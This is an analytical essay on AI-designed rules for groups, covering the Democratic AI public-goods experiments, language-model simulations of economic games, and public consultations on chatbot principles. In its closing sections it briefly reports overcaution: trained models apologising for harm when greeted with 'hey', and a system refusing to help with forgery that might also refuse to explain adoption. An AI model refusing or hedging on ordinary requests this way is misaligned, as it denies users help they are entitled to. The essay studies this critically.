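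The liberal egalitarian column matters most because that rule was the strongest rival. Where endowments were unequal, the AI's rule got 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 percent, which is close to a tie. Most of its lead came from groups where everyone had 10 coins. In those groups the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because players who contribute the same fraction of their endowment contribute the same number of coins. Both rules return 1.6 coins for every coin contributed, so players do best by contributing everything.

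The AI's rule beat one that already gave everybody the right incentive. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review that covers this experiment, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest that the AI's rule did better because it overpaid generous players, so that people learned to contribute sooner. Once everyone contributes 10 coins, each player receives an equal share of 16 under either rule, so the lead might have shrunk in a longer trial.

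Under the greatest inequality, the AI's rule probably lost. Koster and colleagues combined the groups in the first two rows, reported 47.4 percent, and found no reliable difference. But their published test could detect only whether the AI's rule did better, not whether it did worse. If all 372 votes in the first row were independent, a result as far from half as 43.5 percent would occur by chance about one time in 80. Members of a group share the same experience, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

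The virtual players predicted that the AI's rule would beat all three philosophical rules at every endowment, and it won in 14 of the 15 cases. They were much worse at predicting the margins. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, they predicted a vote share between 51 and 52 percent every time, while the actual share ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 percent.

The last column tests whether the human data were needed. Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to earn more, instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players. With real people, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. The simulated players still voted by the formula taken from people. The comparison therefore shows the value of modelling how people contribute, but provides little evidence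 about how they vote.

Finally, Koster and colleagues tested the AI's rule against human referees who divided the fund themselves. The AI's rule won 62.4 percent of the votes in the published version and 63.3 percent in the preprint. The 61 referees had all played the game before, had up to an hour of training, and earned £2 for each vote they won. The researchers also delayed the AI's decisions so that players wouldn't vote for it just because it was faster. But the referees had practised on only three full games, while the AI system had trained on millions. The referees also worked only with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The result shows that the AI's rule beat briefly trained amateurs, not that it would beat people who design rules for a living.

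### Do people prefer rules that punish free riders?

The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but adds a threshold. Players who contribute less than about half their endowment get almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that allow free riders to be sanctioned, and cite the 2006 experiment in support.

The votes are weak evidence for this. In the 2006 experiment, players chose between having sanctions and having none. Here, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules also give nothing from the fund to someone who contributes nothing, and the threshold extends this treatment to people who contribute a little. Only the strict egalitarian rule lets free riders share in the fund. Contributions fell under that rule, so players had a financial reason to vote against it whatever they thought of free riders.

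Another difference is that peer punishment destroys the money it takes from players, while the AI's rule gives whatever it withholds from one player to the others, at no cost to them. A player who contributes a lot and cares only about money would welcome that.

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees. Their answers to "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" predicted their votes far better than any other answer. Views about fairness and collaboration also predicted votes, but people may have given those answers to justify a vote they had already cast. Only the answers about which referee was more lenient did not predict votes, so probably not many people valued strictness for its own sake.

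Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, provide some evidence that the threshold is not just a product of the voting formula, with its bias towards high contributions. They replaced the formula with a simple model that learned from people's votes, using everybody's endowments, contributions and payouts. They also dropped the rival rules. People played two games under the same version of the AI's rule and voted for the game they preferred, and the system learned from the chance differences between the games.

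After this loop had run seven times, with 1,656 people, a similar threshold had appeared. In one case where the poorer players had 8 coins each, a richer player who gave nothing while the others gave 2 each received about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6 percent under the seventh. The final rule got 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian one, a lead that could just about be due to chance.

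So the threshold seems to be a fairly robust way to win votes in this game. But voters are comparing the outcomes of two games, and may simply prefer the one in which they received more. An experimenter could test whether people want the threshold itself by offering the AI's rule with and without it, with the voter earning the same either way. Anyone who still preferred the version with the threshold would have a reason other than money.

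### Checking how the votes were collected

The election was careful in several ways. Everyone tried both rules, and half of the groups started with each. The votes also affected later play, so if three of the four players voted for rule A, they had a 75 percent chance of playing the last four rounds under it. This works like drawing one voter at random, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. But the stakes were small, since a player who expected to earn 2 coins more per round under A could gain only $0.25 \times 4 \times 2 = 2$ coins on average by voting for it.

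Ten rounds may have been too few. In the first experiment, contributions were still changing within ten rounds under the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules. Nobody described the rules to the players, who had to work out each one from its results, so rules that were quick to learn had an advantage.

Koster and colleagues didn't ask for a vote before the trial, so their results don't show whether people would have agreed to the AI's rule without trying it. This gap matters because people's first and last choices differ greatly in other experiments. The referees were labelled only "A" and "B" on screen, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if they knew that an AI system was the referee, or if they were given a description of the rule instead.

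They also didn't ask players how much they expected the others to contribute. That matters less here than in the tax experiments, because voters had just seen the same three people play under both rules and had only four rounds left. But a player who thought the others were about to learn to cooperate under one rule might still vote for it despite having earned less under it in the trial.

The display may also have influenced votes. All players began with ten rounds in which the fund was split equally. After that, the screen showed an equal split as the "original" earnings, next to the earnings after the referee's changes, so the strict egalitarian referee appeared to do nothing. Under the other rules, some players saw the referee take coins from them, though no earlier rule had paid them those coins.

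Koster and colleagues report that people still preferred the AI's rule in extra sessions that added a block of libertarian rounds after the opening block, but they give no figures. These sessions only added practice under another rule, so they also don't show what would happen if the screen left out the equal split, which would be easy to test.

| Rival to the AI's rule | What the vote supports | What it leaves open |
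|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Most people prefer a rule that rewards contributing, once they have tried both | Whether they would still prefer it if contributions held up under equal shares |
| Libertarian | Most people prefer the AI's rule at every level of inequality | Whether poorer players wanted fairness or just more coins |
| Liberal egalitarian | The AI's rule is more popular when endowments are equal, and about as popular when they aren't | Whether the lead would survive a longer trial |
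| Rule trained on "rational" players | People turn against a rule that drives the richer player to stop contributing | Whether they would object if that player kept contributing |
| Human referees | People prefer the AI's rule to the decisions of briefly trained amateurs | How it would do against experts, or if players knew who the referee was |

### Three votes against one

With three poorer players and one richer one, a system that maximises votes could try to take everything from the richer player. The rule trained on "rational" players went far in that direction, and failed because richer human players stopped contributing. Their ability to withhold money protected them. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as patients who need expensive care, would not have this protection.

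Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, but argue that the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they usually do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective. One such protection would be the minimum level of welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested for chatbot answers.

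The system's objective also protected minorities slightly more than majority rule would. It maximised the total number of votes, so winning all four was better than winning three, whereas a pure majority objective would give no value to the fourth vote. The protection is weak, though, because a vote counts the same whether the voter stands to lose one coin or everything.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the method "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also involves political leadership, organised groups and public debate, and that people may change their minds during a debate. A system that collects votes and optimises for them leaves no room for that.

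Koster and colleagues say they are proposing a research method, not government by AI. In the preprint, they add that people choose the rival rules and decide whether to use the result. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI system will govern by itself, but it doesn't settle who those people should be, and choosing the rival rules gives them a good deal of influence. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later agreed that training on votes gives only "a limited version of democracy", and hoped that AI systems that work with language could help people deliberate.

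They also point out that people who know their behaviour will train a rule may try to steer it. The random draw in the 2022 experiment removed the incentive for strategic voting only within a single game. If the same people had to live under the next version of the rule, they could gain by voting or contributing in a way that misled the system.

Another difficulty is that virtual players imitate how people behaved under old rules, but designing a new rule requires predicting how people will behave under it. Balaguer and colleagues found that their models became steadily worse at predicting play under later versions of the rule. Collecting new human data each time the rule is revised helps, but people then have to live under unfinished rules. That is harmless in a game, but it could hurt people if the rules governed their taxes.

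### Later rules designed by AI

Later studies have mostly moved away from votes. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a planner to maximise the total earnings of simulated agents whose skills and preferences it must infer. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) tests an AI planner on simulated networks, where each member shares resources with its neighbours. People don't choose rules in either study. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), people voted in every round on how to divide a public fund, at a cost of 0, 1 or 3 units per vote, but no AI system designed the options.

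The closest successor is an experiment by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. A manager hands out units from a common pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 percent, and the pool can hold at most 200 units. This time the AI system maximised players' total earnings. Players earned about 150 percent more under it than under the best of three simple rules, and their earnings were more equal.

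The team then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI's. With $R$ units in the pool, player $i$ receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22},$$

where $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 units the rule splits only about a third of the pool equally, and at 150 almost all of it goes out in proportion to what players returned.

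In a comparison with 80 groups under each rule, players earned more under a retrained version of the AI's rule but shared the earnings more equally under the simple one. They also rated the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. An AI system that maximises earnings can therefore produce a rule that people like less than one with lower earnings.

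However, these were ratings, not choices. Each group played under only one of the two rules, and nothing depended on the answers. The players also read a full explanation of the simple rule, but learned only that the AI manager was trying to make everyone as much money as possible. They may have preferred the simple rule because it was more equal, or because they had been told how it worked. A vote between the two rules, with equally full explanations, would help distinguish between these reasons, but Koster and colleagues didn't hold one.

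## Testing rules on simulated people

An AI system can easily draft 200 rules. Testing each one with as many people as the 2006 experiment had would take 16,800 participants, so designers are tempted to use simulated people first. Koster and colleagues' virtual players had learned from thousands of human games, but most designers have no such data. They can instead have a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, play each participant. This is quick and cheap. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues ran 15-round games with seven simulated players for between 19 cents and about $55 a game, depending on the model. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated citizens even elect a planner every year to set their taxes.

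A simulation useful for testing rules has to reproduce more than people's average contributions. Most participants in the 2006 experiment avoided the sanctioning group at first and moved to it later. Simulated players need to show the same early reluctance if a designer wants to know whether people will sign up for a rule, and the same later migration if the designer wants to know whether they will stay. In both cases, the players also need to respond to punishment as people do, since that response made the sanctioning group worth joining.

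### Language models in the 2006 experiment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the payoffs of the 2006 experiment but cut the number of players from 12 to seven and the number of rounds from 30 to 15. All the players in a game were copies of one model. Before each decision, a copy received the rules, a record of its own last five rounds and anonymous results for everyone. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini played only one because of the cost.

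The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Free riders here are players who gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2006 | 93% (at the end) | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
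| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high | 70.5% | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others. Groups of o1-mini players gradually left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing, often explaining that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini gave roughly the same amount whatever happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation. That seems fair, but all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and are now old, so the pattern may reflect one company's early models more than it reflects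 reasoning.

A designer of rules cares more about which models behave like people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that the best ordinary models closely mirrored people's near-total migration to the sanctioning group, but they compare a human figure from the end of the game with model averages over all rounds. Llama chose between the groups 525 times in its five games and picked the sanctioning group 99.6 percent of the time, so it picked the sanction-free group only twice. At least 33 of its 35 first-round choices, or 94 percent, were therefore for sanctions, compared with 37 percent among people. The same arithmetic gives at least 77 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and at least 63 percent for GPT-4o. Most of these players started in the sanctioning group, so they hardly migrated.

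They also cooperated for different reasons. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama players handed out about 17 rewards for every punishment.

To check their results, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers in the game for two of the models. Llama players gave 18.7 tokens when the fund was multiplied by 1.2, 18.8 when it was multiplied by 2.5, and 18.8 when a punishment took one token instead of three. This stability, which they treat as a sign of robustness, is a serious defect for testing rules, because many rules differ only in such numbers. Tyran and Feld's two fines, for example, differed only in size, and people contributed far more under the large one. The o1-mini players reacted to the multiplier, but they gave less when it was higher (1.4 tokens compared with 4.0). Each variation was a single game, so the small differences mean little.

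The models' training data may also have included accounts of the 2006 experiment. Their instructions used the original paper's names for the groups, "Sanctioning Institution" and "Sanction-Free Institution". A model trained on those accounts might start in the group where people ended up. The simulation's results don't prove this, but it would explain the missing reluctance, and it would make the simulation useless for a rule nobody has written about.

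### Punishment with the wrong effect

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the ordinary four-player game for ten rounds with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5. The k in "level-k" is the number of steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player does what is best against level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a language model plays at a fixed level that depends on the type of game, whereas people learn as they play. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while simulated contributions rose slightly at every model size.

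Teo then let players spend one token to take three from another player. In the human experiments used for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 of the 20 tokens. In the simulation, it lowered them at all six sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

The human benchmark is probably somewhat high, because punishment raised average contributions over whole games by only 7 percent of the endowment in Alsobay and colleagues' much larger online experiment. Still, a simulation in which punishment never helps would lead a designer to discard a rule that often works.

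Retaliation, which seems to explain much of people's punishment of high contributors, was also missing. Among the simulated players, the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, so a rule designed to prevent revenge would look pointless in this simulation. High contributors received more punishment than low ones at three of the six sizes, and at two of those this happened in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

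Teo also gave the same sanction four different names to test whether the word "punishment" caused the result. The table shows the average final-round contribution.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
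| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The harsh word did not consistently lower contributions, and at three of the four sizes it produced the highest contributions of any label. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than its name, depresses cooperation. But contributions also varied with the name. At the three larger sizes, the gap between the best and worst label was bigger than the drop originally attributed to punishment, which was measured with the "deduction" label. In the 7-billion-parameter model, contributions rose slightly instead of falling when the sanction was called a "fee". Without margins of error, we can't tell how much of this is chance. The test measured only contributions, so it doesn't show how a label would change votes.

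Two later studies with other models found similar problems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the final round. A simple formula for a conditional cooperator, with no language model, reproduced the decline in people's contributions. Adding punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and the models that spent most on punishment tended to lose most.

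In simulations by Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*), players who had just been punished contributed no more often in the next round than those who hadn't. Players who had contributed at least the average received 52 percent of the punishment. Telling players that they were willing to spend money to make a point roughly tripled the number of punishments, but they contributed slightly less often (though in larger amounts on average).

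### Simulated votes

No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on a choice between sanctioning and sanction-free groups. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat earlier models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on *BehaviorBench*, whose tasks include predicting how people play economic games and answer personality surveys. The leading general-purpose models came fairly close to human averages, but their answers varied only 53 to 70 percent as much as people's did.

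Too little variety can badly distort a vote. Suppose that people's liking for a rule follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that they vote yes if it is above zero. The share voting yes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $\mu/\sigma = 0.25$, the rule gets 60 percent. Simulated voters with the same average but half the spread would give it 69 percent, and with a quarter of the spread, 84 percent. A simulation can therefore be right about the average opinion and still turn a close vote into a landslide.

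Choosing a model because its averages are close to people's doesn't solve this. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) picked from nine models the one that came closest to people's average cooperation in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. In one of the networks they tested, individual agents' cooperation rates still varied less than half as much as people's.

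*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing simulated and human votes on rules. It used choices between pairs of policy proposals made by 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. Models received some background information about each person and had to make the same choices. In the main Chilean comparison, the models agreed with the person 51 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Across all three countries, swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 percent of the models' choices.

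On Chilean choices held back for testing, the models scored between 53 and 61 percent. Always picking the proposal that was more popular with other Chileans scored 68 percent. That method needs human votes on the same proposals, which don't exist for a new rule, so the comparison was a little unfair to the models. They were also open models of modest size, and stronger ones might do better. But the comparison didn't test whether simulated voters make the same mistakes as people about how others will behave, because nobody had to live under the winning proposal.

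How a rule is presented can also change simulated votes on it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had language models write and vote on laws for a shared fishery. The same law for exiling a member passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come only in a future crisis. People may well respond similarly, but we can't tell without human votes on the same law.

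### Screening rules, and its limits

Simulated players are probably most useful for finding faults in rules. Suppose a rule shares the fund equally among everyone who contributes at least one token. If a simulated player gives exactly one token and collects a full share, the rule has a loophole, even if the player bears little resemblance to a person. Simulations can also reveal instructions that are easy to misread and cases that the rule doesn't cover.

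Predicting which rules people will like is much harder. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept using simulations to decide what to test on people, but not to replace those tests, because simulations that match people in one setting may still be systematically wrong in another. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people. The models also produced effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none, depending on the model.

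A single model with both of those rates would be worthless for screening. If 20 of the 200 rules really work, about 16 of them would pass the simulation, along with about 149 of the 180 that don't. Roughly one in ten of the rules that passed would work, the same as before screening.

A designer can measure this problem by testing some rejected rules on people as well. If the simulation picks ten rules, the designer should add ten drawn at random from the other 190. If people like the random ten about as much as the chosen ten, the screening achieved nothing. The designer could also use several models and keep any rule that does well in some and badly in others. According to *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules shifts simulated outcomes about as much as changing the model family does, so one model's ranking of two rules could easily be a quirk of that model.

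An AI system that searches for the best rule makes these problems worse, because it will favour rules that score well because of the simulation's mistakes. The rule that Koster and colleagues trained on "rational" players failed with real people in this way.

Simulated votes can also supplement human ones. Hullman and colleagues describe statistical methods that use a human sample to correct a larger simulated one. In the simplest version, if $Y_i$ is the real vote of person $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $f_i$ is the simulated vote, the estimated support is

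$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where the first sum covers many people with only simulated votes and the second covers $n$ people with both. If 68 percent of the large sample vote yes in the simulation, and the simulation overstates support by 24 points among the people who really voted, the estimate is 44 percent.

This removes the bias if the real voters are a random sample of the same population, but it may barely reduce the number of human voters needed. When votes split evenly and the simulation matches a fraction $a$ of them, the best weighting of the simulated votes reduces that number by at most a fraction $(2a-1)^2$. This limit is 2 percent at the 57 percent agreement found in Chile, and would be 64 percent at 90 percent agreement. The method still needs real votes on every rule it estimates.

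### A validation test

Before relying on simulated choices even for screening, a designer should compare them with human choices that played no part in building the simulation:

1. **Hold back whole rules.** Holding back only some of the players shows whether the simulation can fill gaps in a known experiment. To judge new rules, it has to predict choices under rules it has never encountered, preferably from unpublished experiments. Some should reverse a familiar result. When Bin Tareaf changed a well-known bargaining game so that refusing an offer paid 40 points, only one of 12 models refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.
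2. **Fix the model, the instructions and the margins first.** Otherwise the designer can keep adjusting the instructions until the results look human. Bin Tareaf published the margins before running any games, and allowed contributions to differ from people's by 10 percent of the endowment.
3. **Compare the whole path.** The list should include the share choosing sanctions in the first and last rounds, the change in contributions when punishment becomes available, what people do after being punished, and how much individuals and groups vary.
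4. **Require a demonstrated match.** A small study can fail to detect a difference simply because it is small. If $d$ is the gap between simulated and human results, $SE$ is its standard error and $m$ is the margin, the simulation should pass only if $|d| + 1.645\,SE < m$.
5. **Include simple rivals.** These could be a formula for conditional cooperation, a voter who picks whichever rule paid more in the trial, and the vote share of the most similar rule already tested. A language model that can't beat them adds nothing.
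6. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Swap the order of the rules, reword them without changing their meaning, and repeat the test with another model. The ranking of the rules should survive.

The fourth step needs more human data than most of these experiments provide. In the first round of the 2006 experiment, 37 percent of the 84 players chose sanctions, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points at 90 percent confidence. If the allowed difference is 10 points, a simulation would have to come within about 1 point of the human figure to pass. With first choices from around 200 people, a perfectly accurate simulation would have an 80 percent chance of passing. Testing later choices requires many more people, because players in the same population influence one another, and the 84 people in 2006 formed only seven populations.

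A simulation that passes its test can be trusted to some degree for similar rules and similar people. It needs testing again if the designer moves from fines to exclusion, or from students to the members of an online forum. The people who will live under the rules should still make the final choice between those that remain.

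## Asking people which rules an AI system should propose or follow

AI developers have started asking the public how their systems should behave, but they mostly ask about rules that none of the participants have tried. In 2023, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* let Americans vote on principles for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings of chatbot answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced the "Habermas machine", a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group might endorse.

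| | Collective Constitutional AI | Model Spec survey | Habermas machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 5,734 people, many of them in small discussion groups |
| What they judged | Proposed rules, one at a time | Four answers to a user's message | Draft statements of the group's view |
| Had they lived under the options? | No | No | No |
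| Did the choice change what they lived under? | No, it shaped a research model | Possibly, if they used OpenAI's models | No |
| What happened next | Anthropic trained a small model on the popular rules | OpenAI staff adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others | The group received the winning statement |

### Voting on a chatbot's principles

Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing statements or add their own. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per statement. The organisers later removed most of the statements as duplicates, off-topic or otherwise unsuitable, which left 275. Even if every vote had gone to those 275, they would have averaged about 139 votes each. The margin of error for an evenly split statement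 is 17 percentage points with 34 votes and 8 with 139, so some of the close results were probably due to chance.

The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but included only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. Anthropic added this filter because people in the pilots were confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI.

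The text that trained the model also differed from the statements participants voted on. Anthropic merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form its training method needed, so "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" became part of a longer principle beginning "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism". Merging stops an idea from gaining weight only because many people submitted a version of it. But duplicates also show what the majority cares about, and Anthropic was unsure whether it had made the right trade-off.

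The final list included only statements with support in both of the opinion groups that the voting software had identified. This requirement excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The method finds rules that few people mind, but it doesn't settle disputes that a chatbot still has to answer questions about.

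Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using a list written by its staff. The lists shared about half of their ideas. The choice of list made little difference on most of the tests. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the models did equally well on language and mathematics and expressed similar political views. The public's model showed less social bias, especially about disability. Anthropic trained both models on the same set of user messages, some of which may have had nothing to do with the public's principles, and calls this a likely mistake. It would have been useful to invite the voters back to try both models and vote again.

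Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But its staff led the writing of *Claude’s Constitution*, the much longer document it published in January 2026, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These discussions may bring up considerations that a poll would miss, but the participants did not choose between rules.

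### Inferring rules from ranked answers

Each participant in OpenAI's study saw between 5 and 20 messages from imaginary users, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants weren't asked to read the Model Spec. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret, because the model had already learned from human preferences and might have agreed with people whatever the Spec contained. Running the model again without the Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much of the agreement depends on the Spec.

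Where people and the model disagreed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec that would explain the difference. An AI model proposed the changes in one version of this process, and a researcher did in another. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the system to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI model had missed. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, and acknowledges that it would have to ask people about a change and its effects to know what they thought of it.

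A rule applies to everybody, so someone may like a persuasive political message in one conversation without wanting a system that writes millions of them. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered whether permissive rules could allow large-scale manipulation, but the participants had ranked single answers, so they had no reason to think about this.

In a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied why the same roughly 1,000 people preferred some answers. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and added their own. In a test with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, participants preferred the answer that better met the criteria slightly more than 60 percent of the time. The criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. An average ranking can therefore be fairly predictable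 even when individuals disagree a lot.

For each message, Hitzig and colleagues also made a short list of up to four popular criteria that didn't conflict, and they warn that this list often reflects the dominant views. A designer can learn from the criteria what people value in an answer, but not what people expect to happen if a system follows the same criterion with everyone.

The messages in both studies came from the February 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure support for the current version.

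### Agreeing on a statement

In the Habermas machine experiments, each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and used these predictions to simulate an election. Members then ranked the winning drafts themselves and criticised the top one, which the system revised. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) estimate that the whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

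More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share.

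When people are choosing rules, though, agreement on a statement can be misleading. Five people might all endorse "everyone should use a fair share, with proportionate consequences for overuse" while disagreeing about whether the fine should be 1 point or 10. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among them. If all five underestimate how well a fine would work, they can sincerely agree to reject it. The machine is probably more useful for drafting options and bringing out objections before a trial than for replacing the vote afterward.

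### What carries over from the laboratory

People in the laboratory experiments made poor forecasts because they didn't know how others would respond to a rule. Members of the public know even less about how millions of strangers will respond, so their votes should also reflect both what they want and what they expect to happen. The exact numbers shouldn't carry over, though, so the 93 percent of participants who ended up under sanctions in a 2006 experiment can't be used to predict how many users of an online forum would accept fines.

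The laboratory groups usually had 3 to 12 people, who played for an hour or two, mainly for money. The experimenters often knew which rule would earn everyone the most, so they could call some votes mistakes. No such standard exists for whether a chatbot should discuss religion with children. Two people can predict the effects perfectly and still disagree without either being mistaken.

Rules also work differently in large populations, where people can't see what most others are doing and have years to find loopholes, adjust their habits or campaign for a different rule. Each person learns less from a vote about the people they will deal with, which may be why the benefit of choosing a rule seems to shrink in larger groups.

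Rules for AI systems are also harder to judge because the system may not behave as the text suggests. In most of the laboratory experiments with fines, a computer applied the fine exactly as written. But when Anthropic first trained models for its public-input project, some of them answered "hey" by apologising for earlier "inappropriate and harmful" responses, because the training had put too much weight on avoiding harm. Few people would vote against avoiding harm, but most would not want a chatbot that behaves this way. People therefore need to try the trained system as well as read its rules, and a new version may need a new trial.

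Experience can help with contested values too. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system took account of waiting time and expected years of life. The experience of people on the waiting list suggested that this reasonable-sounding system treated some groups unfairly. After many rounds of consultation, it was replaced by a system that weighed ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years, which is a good reason to look for such problems in a trial.

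Comparing people who happen to have experience with people who don't is quicker but much less reliable. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), 54 percent of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't use it. Using AI may have reassured the daily users, or people who were less worried may have been quicker to start using it.

### When people should judge a rule without trying it

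One message in OpenAI's studies asked for help forging documents and paying bribes to adopt a child from Guatemala. People can reject a rule that lets a chatbot help with this without first spending a month with such a chatbot. A trial would put children at risk, and the children would have no vote. Users who got what they wanted might even come to support the rule.

Some moral objections also don't depend on predicting a rule's effects. A person who thinks it is wrong for an AI system to help forge adoption papers will probably think so however many people ask for it. For limits like these, an abstract judgement is the right thing to collect. A vote after a trial could be worse evidence, because people can get used to things they had good reason to oppose.

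However, many statements that sound like moral limits depend on facts. One participant in Anthropic's project proposed that "AI should not give advice". Someone might support this because they think only humans should give advice, or because they expect people to follow bad advice from a machine. In the second case, a trial could change their mind. Even a sound limit can have bad side effects. For example, a system that refuses to help with forgery might also refuse to explain how adoption works.

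*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) sensibly divides the work between the public, who set the objectives, and experts, who write rules to achieve them. In a case study on mental health, about 96 percent of the public agreed with the objectives. Objectives that popular are probably broad, so the experts may be left to settle much of the real disagreement when they write the rules. Trials of those rules would give the public a say in that too.

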